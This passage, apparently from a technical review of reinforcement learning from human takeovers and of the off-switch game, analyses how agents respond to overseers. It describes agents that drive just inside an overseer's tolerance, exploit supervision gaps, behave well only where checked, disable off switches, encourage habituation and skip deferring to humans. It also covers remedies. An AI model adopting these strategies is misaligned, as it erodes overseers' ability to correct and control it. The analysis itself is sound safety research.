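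PACT's "counterfactual advantage" compares the estimated values of two actions at the moment of the takeover. Despite its name, it doesn't estimate whether the run would have gone better if the robot had acted differently earlier.

To apply the standard, the designer has to choose the alternative action and work out where it would have led, which takes a simulator or some way of returning the robot to the same state. They also have to know whether the overseer would have taken over in a run that never happened. A person could watch the replays and decide, but 50 continuations for each of 49 steps would mean 2,450 replays for a single takeover. The designer would probably use a model of the overseer instead, and any error in its threshold would lead to errors in the blame. If the model was too strict, it might predict a takeover even if the robot had kept to a safe speed at step 10, and the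 fatal action would look harmless.

For the slow drift, whether a step is to blame also depends on what the robot does after that step is changed. If it resumes drifting, the takeover comes one step later, so none of the thirty steps is to blame even though together they caused it. If it drives competently from then on, changing any of the thirty could have avoided the takeover, so all of them are to blame. A designer can get a more useful answer by finding the shortest stretch of the drift whose replacement would have made the takeover unnecessary.

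## Training an agent to avoid takeovers

In RLIF, the penalty of −1 for the last step before a takeover is the only reward the agent gets. Nobody specifies the task, so the agent can learn it only to the extent that the overseer steps in when the agent does it badly.

### From an extra penalty to the only reward

Saunders and colleagues added their penalty to the game's score, so the agent learned to play from the score and needed the penalty only to learn what to avoid. After four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over supervision. It blocked every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and cut deaths in Road Runner from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

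A comparison agent received the penalty, but nothing blocked its actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the agent never completely stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty exceeded anything it could gain from the rest of the game. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten, so it had to cause occasional catastrophes to relearn how bad they were. A takeover penalty has this weakness in general, because an agent that avoids takeovers stops getting reminders of what causes them.

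Supervision also takes longer when mistakes are rare. The Pong classifier needed about 120 examples of catastrophic actions. The untrained agent attempted one every 166 steps, so a person who spent 0.8 seconds on each step could collect them in about four hours. If the agent had attempted one every 100,000 steps, collecting them would have taken 110 days.

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used no task reward. A small wheeled robot drove along pavements, followed by a person with a remote control who took over when it hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway. The person took over 1,926 times in 17.4 km, about once every nine metres. A neural network learned to predict, from the camera image and a planned series of turns, the probability of a takeover at each step. The robot then chose the series for which these probabilities had the lowest sum.

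On 2.3 km of new pavement, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between takeovers, compared with 13.4 for behavioural cloning. A reinforcement learning method trained on the same data, with a reward of −1 for each takeover and 0 otherwise, averaged only 2.0 metres. RLIF uses essentially the same reward, so the choice of learning algorithm matters a great deal. Kahn and colleagues note that they could not replicate the competing methods perfectly.

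They argue that a robot learns the task by learning to avoid takeovers. In their experiment this was nearly guaranteed, because the robot controlled only its heading. A robot that could also brake might have avoided takeovers by parking on the pavement, where it would never have hit anything or entered the street.

### RLIF's assumptions and its bound

RLIF alternates between supervised runs and value learning on all the data collected so far, including the steps the overseer controlled. Luo and colleagues used an existing learning algorithm without changing it.

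Their analysis assumes the noisy value-gap rule with tolerance δ. It also assumes that the overseer would never object to their own policy, or to the reference policy whose values they judge by. An agent that causes as few takeovers as possible then keeps the gap within δ everywhere. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, its expected return V^π̃ satisfies

$$V^*-V^{\tilde\pi}\;\le\;\min\{V^*-V^{\text{ref}},\;V^*-V^{\text{exp}}\}+\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

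Here V* is the best possible return, V^ref is the reference policy's return and V^exp is the overseer's. The first term is how far the better of these two policies falls short of V*. In the second term, ε is the share of steps on which the agent acts differently from the reference policy or from the overseer, whichever share is larger. Each such step loses at most δ, and dividing by 1 − γ adds up the losses over the run. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 2, out of a maximum return of 100. With a tolerance of δ = 5, the second term would be 100, and even an agent that achieves nothing would satisfy the bound.

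The overseer in the proof is stricter than the one in the experiments. In the proof, the overseer objects if the agent's action is more than δ worse than either the reference policy's choice or their own, with each comparison judged by the values of the policy that made the choice. In the experiments, the overseer compares the action only with their own choice, so an unskilled overseer sets a low standard.

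The overseer with an absolute threshold stops every action in the narrow stretch of the corridor, so they violate the assumption that they would tolerate their own policy. An agent whose only reward is the takeover penalty would learn to turn back before reaching that stretch.

### Results by the overseer's skill

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with simulated overseers of varying skill. One group took over according to the value gap and the other at random. The table gives results for a robot hand that had to turn a pen (success rate in per cent) and a one-legged hopping robot (score, with a reference expert at 100).

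| Task and overseer's own level | RLIF, value-gap takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen, 40% | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Pen, 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Hopper, 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper, 40% | 108 | 104 | 41 |
| Hopper, 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With value-gap takeovers, the hopper did equally well under all three overseers, although the weakest could barely hop. HG-DAgger copies the overseer's corrections, so it did worse under less skilled overseers.

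Random takeovers contain no information about the actions they interrupt, and RLIF usually did worse with them. It still learned something, probably because steps under the overseer's control never incur a penalty, which makes the overseer's actions look better than the agent's. The results for the two-legged walker fit this explanation, since its score with random takeovers fell from 107 to 76 to 19 as the overseer's skill decreased.

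In these tests, RLIF learned both from takeovers and from between 10 and 50 runs by an expert policy. Every reward in those runs was set to 0, so the agent began with examples of good behaviour that had never led to a takeover. Behavioural cloning scored 54 on the pen task and 65 on the hopper task. RLIF had the same kind of expert data when the takeovers were random, so the gap between the two RLIF columns better measures how much well-judged takeovers help.

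Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm, starting from five imperfect demonstrations per task. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, succeeding in all 20 test attempts after six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, with a success rate of 95%. The operator stepped in whenever the robot seemed to be doing less well than it could. Supervision this strict enforces most of the task, whereas most safety supervision is much laxer.

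### What the absence of takeovers leaves open

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, an earlier version of their geometry paper, object that avoiding takeovers is often necessary for a task but not sufficient. The later version expresses the objection in terms of *visitation frequencies*. A policy's visitation frequency for a state-action pair is the share of its time that it spends there, with later steps counting less:

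$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

These frequencies add up to 1. If φ(s,a) is the probability of a takeover, the policy's overall takeover rate is the average of φ(s,a) weighted by these frequencies. Its average true reward is calculated with the same weights.

When there are finitely many states and actions, the frequencies that policies can achieve form a solid with flat sides. A weighted sum of these frequencies reaches its minimum on a face of that solid, meaning a corner, an edge, a side or the whole solid. Training an agent to avoid takeovers confines it to that face.

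Suppose the corridor is a loop that looks the same everywhere, so the robot is always in the same state. At each step, steering to the centre earns a true reward of 10, holding straight earns 8 and drifting earns 3. The robot's frequencies for the three actions add up to 1, so the possible combinations form a triangle with a corner for each action.

| What the overseer stops | Behaviours without a takeover | Largest difference in reward |
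|---|---|---|
| Everything except steering to the centre | One corner | 0 |
| Drifting | One edge | 2 |
| Only disasters, which this robot can't cause | The whole triangle | 7 |

The last column is a measure of how informative the takeovers are. With D_min for the face and r* for the true reward, it is

$$\Delta=\max_{d,\,d'\in D_{\min}}\;\sum_{s,a}\big(d(s,a)-d'(s,a)\big)\,r^*(s,a)$$

If Δ is small, the agent's choice of takeover-free behaviour hardly matters, because each is within Δ of the best of them. But Δ only measures differences between behaviours on the face. If the overseer stops the best behaviour overall, Δ can be 0 while the agent performs badly.

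A single harmless but useless option can make Δ large. Suppose the robot can also stand still, which earns nothing and never leads the overseer to take over. Even if the overseer stops every behaviour except standing still and steering to the centre, Δ rises from 0 to 10. RLIF gives both of these behaviours a reward of 0, so it does not train the agent to prefer steering to the centre.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that no clever choice rule can fix this in general. If the face contains at least two different behaviours, then for any rule that selects one of them, there is a true reward under which another would have been better. Luo and colleagues' own appendix points the same way. Their proof shows that any policy that is optimal under one tolerance δ stays optimal under a larger one, so the set of optimal policies can only grow as the overseer gets laxer. (The lemma states the opposite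 direction, apparently by mistake.)

The lunar lander that kept away from the ground is an example. Pronovost and colleagues defined its overseer by plotting an expert's landings and choosing a region the expert never entered. RLIF's agents also avoided the ground under other overseers defined this way, and their behaviour varied a lot between training runs. On another task, a simulated two-legged runner trained with RLIF bounced up and down and crept forward.

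### RIFT: staying close to a prior policy

Engineers seldom supervise a completely untrained agent. They usually have a *prior policy*, π_0, from demonstrations or simulation, which does the task imperfectly. RIFT (residual intervention fine-tuning) uses this policy to choose among behaviours that the overseer treats alike. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

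The last part, the KL divergence, is zero when the agent's action probabilities match the prior policy's, and grows when the agent favours actions that the prior policy rarely took. The weight ω sets how much the divergence counts in the objective, which is the same as RLIF's when ω = 0.

When ω is positive but very small, the agent puts avoiding takeovers first and, among the behaviours that avoid them, picks the one closest to the prior policy. In the loop, suppose the overseer stops the agent only when it drifts. For comparison, the table includes an agent that also avoids takeovers but otherwise acts as randomly as possible, a tendency built into the learning algorithms used here.

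| Action | True reward | Prior policy | Avoids takeovers, otherwise random | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer to the centre | 10 | 20% | 33% | 27% |
| Hold straight | 8 | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Drift | 3 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Stand still | 0 | 5% | 33% | 7% |
| Average reward | | 6.75 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

RIFT removes the drifting and keeps the agent's other behaviours in the same proportions. The random agent also stops drifting, but it is worse than the prior policy because it stands still a third of the time. RIFT's agent also stands still occasionally, since neither the overseer nor the prior policy discourages it enough.

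The guarantee is about takeovers. For any positive ω, the policy that maximizes RIFT's objective causes fewer takeovers than the prior policy did, unless the prior policy already caused as few as possible. Better performance on the task requires a further condition. Pronovost and colleagues show that a small penalty moves the agent closer to the expert, to a first approximation, if

$$\sum_{s,a}\phi(s,a)\,\big(d^{\pi}(s,a)-d^{\text{expert}}(s,a)\big)>0$$

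In words, takeovers must be more likely for the actions the agent takes than for those the expert would take. In the loop, the prior policy drifts 25% of the time and the expert never does, so the sum is 0.25. If takeovers were equally likely everywhere, the sum would be 0. It could be negative if the overseer always stepped in just before the agent finished the task, and avoiding takeovers would then do harm.

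### Tests of RIFT

The main experiments used the lunar lander, a prior policy that landed successfully about half the time, and an overseer who followed the value-gap rule with a tolerance of 5, 3 or 1. RLIF and RIFT both started from the prior policy. Agents trained with RLIF forgot the prior policy's behaviour and succeeded only with the strictest overseer, at a tolerance of 1. RIFT did better at every tolerance, with the largest advantage under lax overseers. The best ω was higher when the overseer was laxer, but any value within a factor of about ten of the best worked nearly as well.

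Missed stops did little harm to RIFT. When the simulated overseer missed 95% of the steps where it should have stopped the agent, RIFT's agent landed in 97% of runs, compared with 53% for RLIF's. False alarms did more damage because each one ends a run early, so what would have happened next is never observed. When a good run had a 90% chance of a false alarm, RIFT's success rate was 91%. When that chance rose to 99%, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's.

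When the overseer's criterion would have stopped even the expert on some landings, RIFT's agent found a new solution. It approached the landing area more slowly than the expert and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. But when the criterion was based on the lander's horizontal motion, the agent sometimes crashed, because hitting the ground did not trigger a takeover.

Pronovost and colleagues also constructed a case in which RIFT should fail by training a prior policy from scratch on the takeover penalty alone. This policy landed about as often as the earlier prior policy, but using it gave RIFT no meaningful advantage over RLIF. To help, a prior policy has to contain information that the takeovers don't. Staying close to a random policy was worse than having no prior policy, and with ω = 100 the agent never improved.

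The method can fail if training treats an emergency stop as a true ending. Although a stop ends the run, Pronovost and colleagues set the learning target for the last step to −1 + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of carrying on from the next state, instead of the more obvious −1. When they treated stops as true endings and removed the −1 penalty, the agent still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. Ending early meant losing all later reward, and that loss outweighed the influence of the prior policy.

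The overseers in these experiments were all programs, so the results show that takeovers can leave a task badly underspecified, but not how underspecified it would be with human overseers. Most people would probably lose patience with a lander that hovered forever, and a takeover prompted by impatience would give the agent information that this program's stops did not.

### When avoiding takeovers is enough

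RLIF's assumption holds if the overseer would intervene in every kind of failure, including slow and harmless ones, and would allow at least one good way of doing the task. The operator in the peg experiment came close to meeting this condition, but a safety driver told to intervene only in dangerous situations does not meet it. Designers could check before training by showing the overseer a robot that stands still, goes in circles or works at half speed. If the overseer doesn't intervene in one of these cases, an agent trained only on takeovers may learn to behave that way.

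Restricting the agent's options can help, as it did on the pavements, where the robot could not choose to stop. Otherwise the missing information has to come from another source, most directly a task reward. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, combined a task reward with emergency stops and found that the stops greatly reduced the data needed to learn but made the final policy slightly worse. *UniIntervene* (2026) defines the objective as the task reward minus a fixed penalty for each takeover.

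But a task reward also encourages the agent to exploit gaps in the supervision. In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by going on to the second. An early version of Saunders and colleagues' classifier blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed, apparently because the classifier didn't detect the danger there. Correcting mistakes in the training labels and retraining the classifier cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

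If no task reward is available, the next best source of information about the task is a prior policy that was not learned from takeovers. The agent will keep any of that policy's faults that the overseer tolerates. Corrections can repair some of these faults because they show the agent what to do instead.

In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) combined all of these sources on a real, human-supervised robot arm. They kept a policy trained on 20 demonstrations fixed and trained a second network to adjust its actions. The reward was 10 for success and −2 for failure. Each of the first two takeovers in a run also reduced the reward on the three steps before it, by 0.05 on the last step, 0.03 on the second-last and 0.018 on the third-last. Later takeovers had no penalty. The takeover penalties therefore totalled at most about 0.2, too little to outweigh the reward for success.

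On the easier of two peg tasks, Iavorskaia and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Success rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 8 minutes |
| Without the takeover penalty | 92% | Still not settled after 30 minutes |
| Without imitating human actions | 20% | Still not settled after 30 minutes |

Even a small takeover penalty made training much faster. Removing imitation did far more harm than removing the penalty, so on this task the arm depended more on people's demonstrations than on the timing of their takeovers.

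## Agents that estimate the overseer's tolerance and act just inside it

RLIF trained the lunar lander only to avoid takeovers, so the lander could keep well away from anything its overseer would stop. A robot may also have a task reward that increases with something the overseer dislikes, such as speed. That robot gets the most reward by going nearly as far as the overseer will let it.

### Why the best policy is near the threshold

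Suppose a delivery robot earns more the faster it drives. The overseer likes a speed of 5 best and values it at 10. Each unit of speed above 5 lowers the value by 1, so with B = 5 the overseer's limit is a speed of 10. Under the probit rule, they stop a robot driving at speed *x* with probability Φ((x − 10)/σ). The robot earns *x* if it finishes the run and nothing if the overseer stops it, so its average earnings are

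$$x\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-10}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

| Overseer's error, σ | Best speed | Chance of a stop | Average earnings | Value to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8 | 14% | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 6% | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 0.3% | 9.7 | 5.3 |

The robot drives closer to the limit when the overseer is more predictable. In the last row, the overseer takes over least often but also likes the driving least, so a low takeover rate doesn't show that the overseer is satisfied.

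The trend reverses if the overseer is very erratic. With σ = 10, the best speed is 11.3, which is past the limit, because slowing down hardly lowers the chance of a stop.

When the limit is exact, the argument doesn't depend on the details of the example. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if a limit on cost prevents a higher reward, every best permitted policy uses the whole allowance. This condition would fail if the robot also earned the most reward at a speed of 5, because the limit would then have no effect on it. The theorem also applies only to the best permitted policies, and training a neural network may produce a different one.

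Raising the penalty for a takeover helps only modestly, and even less when σ is small. Suppose each stop also carries a penalty of 90, about nine times what the robot can earn in a run. The best speed then falls from 8.4 to 7.3 with σ = 1, but only from 9.73 to 9.65 with σ = 0.1.

People behave a little like this robot. Speeding fines in Germany rise in steps, and Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel (2018), in *Bunching on the Autobahn?*, found modest bunching of drivers just below these steps in more than 150,000 speeding tickets and 290,000 speed measurements.

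Dušek and Traxler (2019), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, studied speed cameras in a suburb of Prague, where the city fined only drivers who exceeded the limit by more than an unannounced margin. Most of the drivers who slowed down after a ticket settled just below the official limit, although they could have driven slightly faster without being fined. A trained agent may be less cautious, since it can collect far more experience than a driver who gets one ticket.

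### Learning where the threshold is

An agent that doesn't know the limit has to allow for its own uncertainty as well as the overseer's errors. Suppose σ = 1 and the robot's estimate of the limit is centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 1.7. The two variances add up to about 4, so for a single run the robot should drive as though σ were 2, at a speed of 7.8. With the same overseer, its best speed rises to 8.4 once it has learned the limit exactly.

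How fast the robot learns depends on where it drives. *Fisher information* measures how much one run reveals about the limit:

$$I(x)=\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\sigma^2\,\Phi(z)\,[1-\Phi(z)]},\qquad z=\frac{x-10}{\sigma}$$

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. After N runs, the standard error of the estimated limit is roughly 1/√(N·I). With σ = 1, reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes this many runs:

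| Speed | Chance of a stop | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 160 |
| 9 | 16% | 230 |
| 8 | 2% | 760 |
| 7 | 0.1% | 6,900 |

A run near the overseer's limit is informative because its outcome is uncertain. The speeds that earn the robot the most reward also produce fairly good data on where the limit is, so the robot doesn't need a separate incentive to test its overseer. A better estimate then lets it drive faster.

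The designer can use the same data to estimate what the overseer will tolerate, though not which of the tolerated speeds they prefer.

### When the overseer gets used to it

The overseer's tolerance may change over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments, and the reviewers whose approval rose most tended to cut their comments most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months.

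Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern better than earned trust. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and all the agents received updates during the study. If the code got better, reviewers could reasonably have approved more of it and found less to comment on.

Some overseers turn their leniency into standing rules. According to Anthropic, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users in June 2026 had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking for approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

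*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) simulates an overseer whose attention drifts. The overseer's trust starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 after each clean episode they watch, up to a cap of 0.95. The chance that they watch the next episode is 1 minus trust. Five clean watched episodes reduce that chance from 50% to 5%, and a single intervention returns it to 100%. These settings are assumptions, but they show how an agent that stays just inside the limit could lower the chance that anyone notices when it crosses the limit.

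Training can amplify the drift. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a loop in which tired overseers approve too readily, developers train the next agent on those approvals, and the training reinforces whatever weakened the overseers' judgment. In the speed example, if the overseer came to accept 11 instead of 10, the robot's best speed with σ = 1 would rise from 8.4 to 9.3. An agent trained on its earnings over many weeks would have an extra reason to encourage that change.

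Familiarity can also make people stricter. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that when unethical requests became rare, participants began to object to innocuous ones. Yet Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) cite many studies, mostly on visual search, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. None of these studies tested whether an agent can shift a person's tolerance by staying close to it.

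### The off-switch game

The robot in the speed example treats its goal as settled. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that for any capable agent of this kind, a possible override is a disadvantage, almost whatever the goal. Even a correctly specified goal of human welfare would only stop the agent from harming the overseers, and it could still gain by making them less likely to use their veto. Clark adds that the incentive reverses for an agent that is unsure of its goal.

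Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse that opposite case. In the off-switch game, the robot aims only to do what is good for the human, but it doesn't know how good its planned action is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. With the threshold at 0, a human who makes no errors stops only harmful actions.

Suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If the robot defers, the human blocks the bad case, and the average is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth

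$$0.6\times4\,(1-e)-0.4\times5\,e=2.4-4.4e$$

This stays above 0.4 until the human errs about 45% of the time. A more confident robot is much less patient with mistakes:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring, no errors | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 45% |
| 90% | 3.1 | 3.6 | 12% |
| 99% | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s². The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is

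$$\Delta=s^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions depend on the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if those decisions were random.

The formula shows why a predictable overseer can have opposite effects on the two robots. With a sharp threshold, the robot with a settled goal can work out exactly how far it can go before the overseer takes control, while the uncertain robot has a better reason to ask.

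A designer can't secure deference just by making the robot extremely unsure. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Excess uncertainty made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### Replies to the game

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that even a small chance of error can make a robot stop deferring. In one example, a robot believes that a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the robot does better by booking without asking.

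The game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. Neth objects that the robot's deference now depends on its prior beliefs about those preferences, and these beliefs are presumably just as hard to specify. The robot may also not value what it could learn by asking, because a robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can reject free information that might mislead it.

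*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that deference can fail even when the human is perfectly rational. In its example, an agent has code that will delete some files. The code is written for either the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the human knows which version is installed.

| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
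| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks without saying which code it has, the human does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. The agent skips the question because it knows which code it has and the human doesn't. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which giving the human more information makes the agent defer less.

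They also cite a proof that the original result holds only if asking for human feedback doesn't reduce the payoff. In the example with values of +4 and −5, acting at once would be better if each question reduced the payoff by more than 2.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that an off switch should work even when the designers have made serious errors, including in the robot's prior. It calls for a small, verified module that can override the robot, and for the robot to have no incentive to remove that module even if much of the robot's design is wrong.

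Some recent experiments are more encouraging. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent learned when to ask and a simulated overseer learned when to check, in scenarios that used software tools. In ten successful training runs, the agent asked in at least 97.9% of risky situations. In safe situations, it went from asking 40% to 50% of the time to below 10%. This shows that an agent can learn to ask selectively when training rewards it, but the simulated overseer had no human tolerance to exploit.

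### Which algorithms respond to being overridden

Whether an agent adapts to its overseer also depends on how it learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with a *modified-action Markov decision process*, in which the executed action can differ from the one the agent's policy chose. They distinguish two ways to avoid overrides. An agent can steer towards situations where overrides are less likely, or it can choose actions that don't trigger one, such as driving at 8.4.

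Algorithms that would learn the same behaviour without overrides can learn different behaviour with them:

- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most, so they can learn both ways of avoiding overrides.
- Q-learning updates the value of the action that was executed, and assumes that it can freely choose the best action next time. It therefore learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened.
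- Sarsa, a related algorithm, has two versions here. "Virtual" Sarsa assumes that its own policy will choose the next action, and ignores overrides as Q-learning does. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that actually comes next, so it takes account of future overrides but not of one at the current step.

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions on a task with a flaw that the agent could exploit for an extra point. The agent could do the task in a simulation or for real. Without the exploit, it earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 for the real task. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first checked its policy in the simulation. If the policy used the exploit there, the supervisor aborted the real run and the agent lost 3 points.

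| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | For real | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Would exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Behaves honestly | Exploits | 3 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The agent that earned the most reward behaved well only where the supervisor checked. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable, despite their low reward, because the supervisor keeps catching them and so learns about the flaw.

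An algorithm that ignores overrides can also ignore damage to its own controls, because it can fail to distinguish between the two. In a second pair of tests, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, but they also drank whisky that made their later movements erratic. The other two algorithms avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

The designer can change the outcome by choosing what to record. If the designer logs a stopped run under the speed the robot chose, the robot will learn through Q-learning to stay below the limit. If the designer logs only the executed action, "stop", the robot's estimate for a speed of 12 will come entirely from runs the overseer let through, so the robot will keep trying to drive as fast as it can.

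A takeover penalty such as RLIF's also ends Q-learning's indifference, because the penalty is part of the reward.

### Remedies

One remedy is to give feedback before the agent reaches the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) uses a penalty that increases progressively, mainly because training tends to become unstable near a hard limit. In the speed example with σ = 0.1, if the robot loses 0.2(x − 5)² for driving above 5, its best speed is 7.5, well below the limit. Halving the penalty raises the best speed to about 9.65, so the feedback has to be strong enough to offset what the robot gains by driving faster. Graded feedback also takes more of the overseer's effort than an occasional takeover.

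Requiring a margin is simpler. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) considers people who adjust their test scores to get past a cut-off, and concludes that the decision-maker should never set the cut-off below the true standard and may want to set it higher. If an automatic guard stopped the robot at 8 instead of 10, with σ = 0.1, the robot would drive at about 7.7. It also couldn't drive at 9 when the overseer would have been happy with that.

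The guard has to enforce the margin, because a robot that is only told the margin could learn from experience that the real limit is 10. If the guard instead refers every borderline case to a person, it may wear that person out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) warns that each referral uses up attention and pushes reviewers towards automatic approval. If the designer keeps resetting the margin to match the overseer's current tolerance, the margin will drift with it. A fixed set of recorded test cases, judged in advance, would give the designer a more stable reference.

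Keeping the limit secret is less reliable. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people still try to get the result they want when they don't know the decision rule. An overseer who deliberately made erratic decisions would keep some robots further from the limit, but would also give an uncertain robot less reason to defer.

These measures leave the robot's goal unchanged. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that in its model, people close to a cut-off prefer easy manipulation to real improvement that takes more effort, even though the manipulation might fail. An agent has no such preference if the overseer's values are its goal and it treats takeovers as evidence about them. It would read frequent stops near 10 as a sign that the overseer dislikes fast driving, and would slow down even where nobody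 was likely to stop it. However, it couldn't learn from takeovers at high speeds that the overseer likes 5 best. For that, it would need corrections, ratings or direct questions, and would have to be uncertain enough to keep asking.

A designer could test which kind of agent they have by moving the threshold without changing what the overseer wants. In the causal diagrams of *Discovering Agents* (2022), an arrow from the override rule to the agent's choice of policy represents an agent that adapts to being overridden. Suppose the designer makes the stop button harder to reach and tells the agent. An agent that treats the threshold as a limit will speed up. An agent that treats it as evidence about values should keep driving as before, since the overseer now stops it later because of the extra effort, not because they prefer higher speeds.
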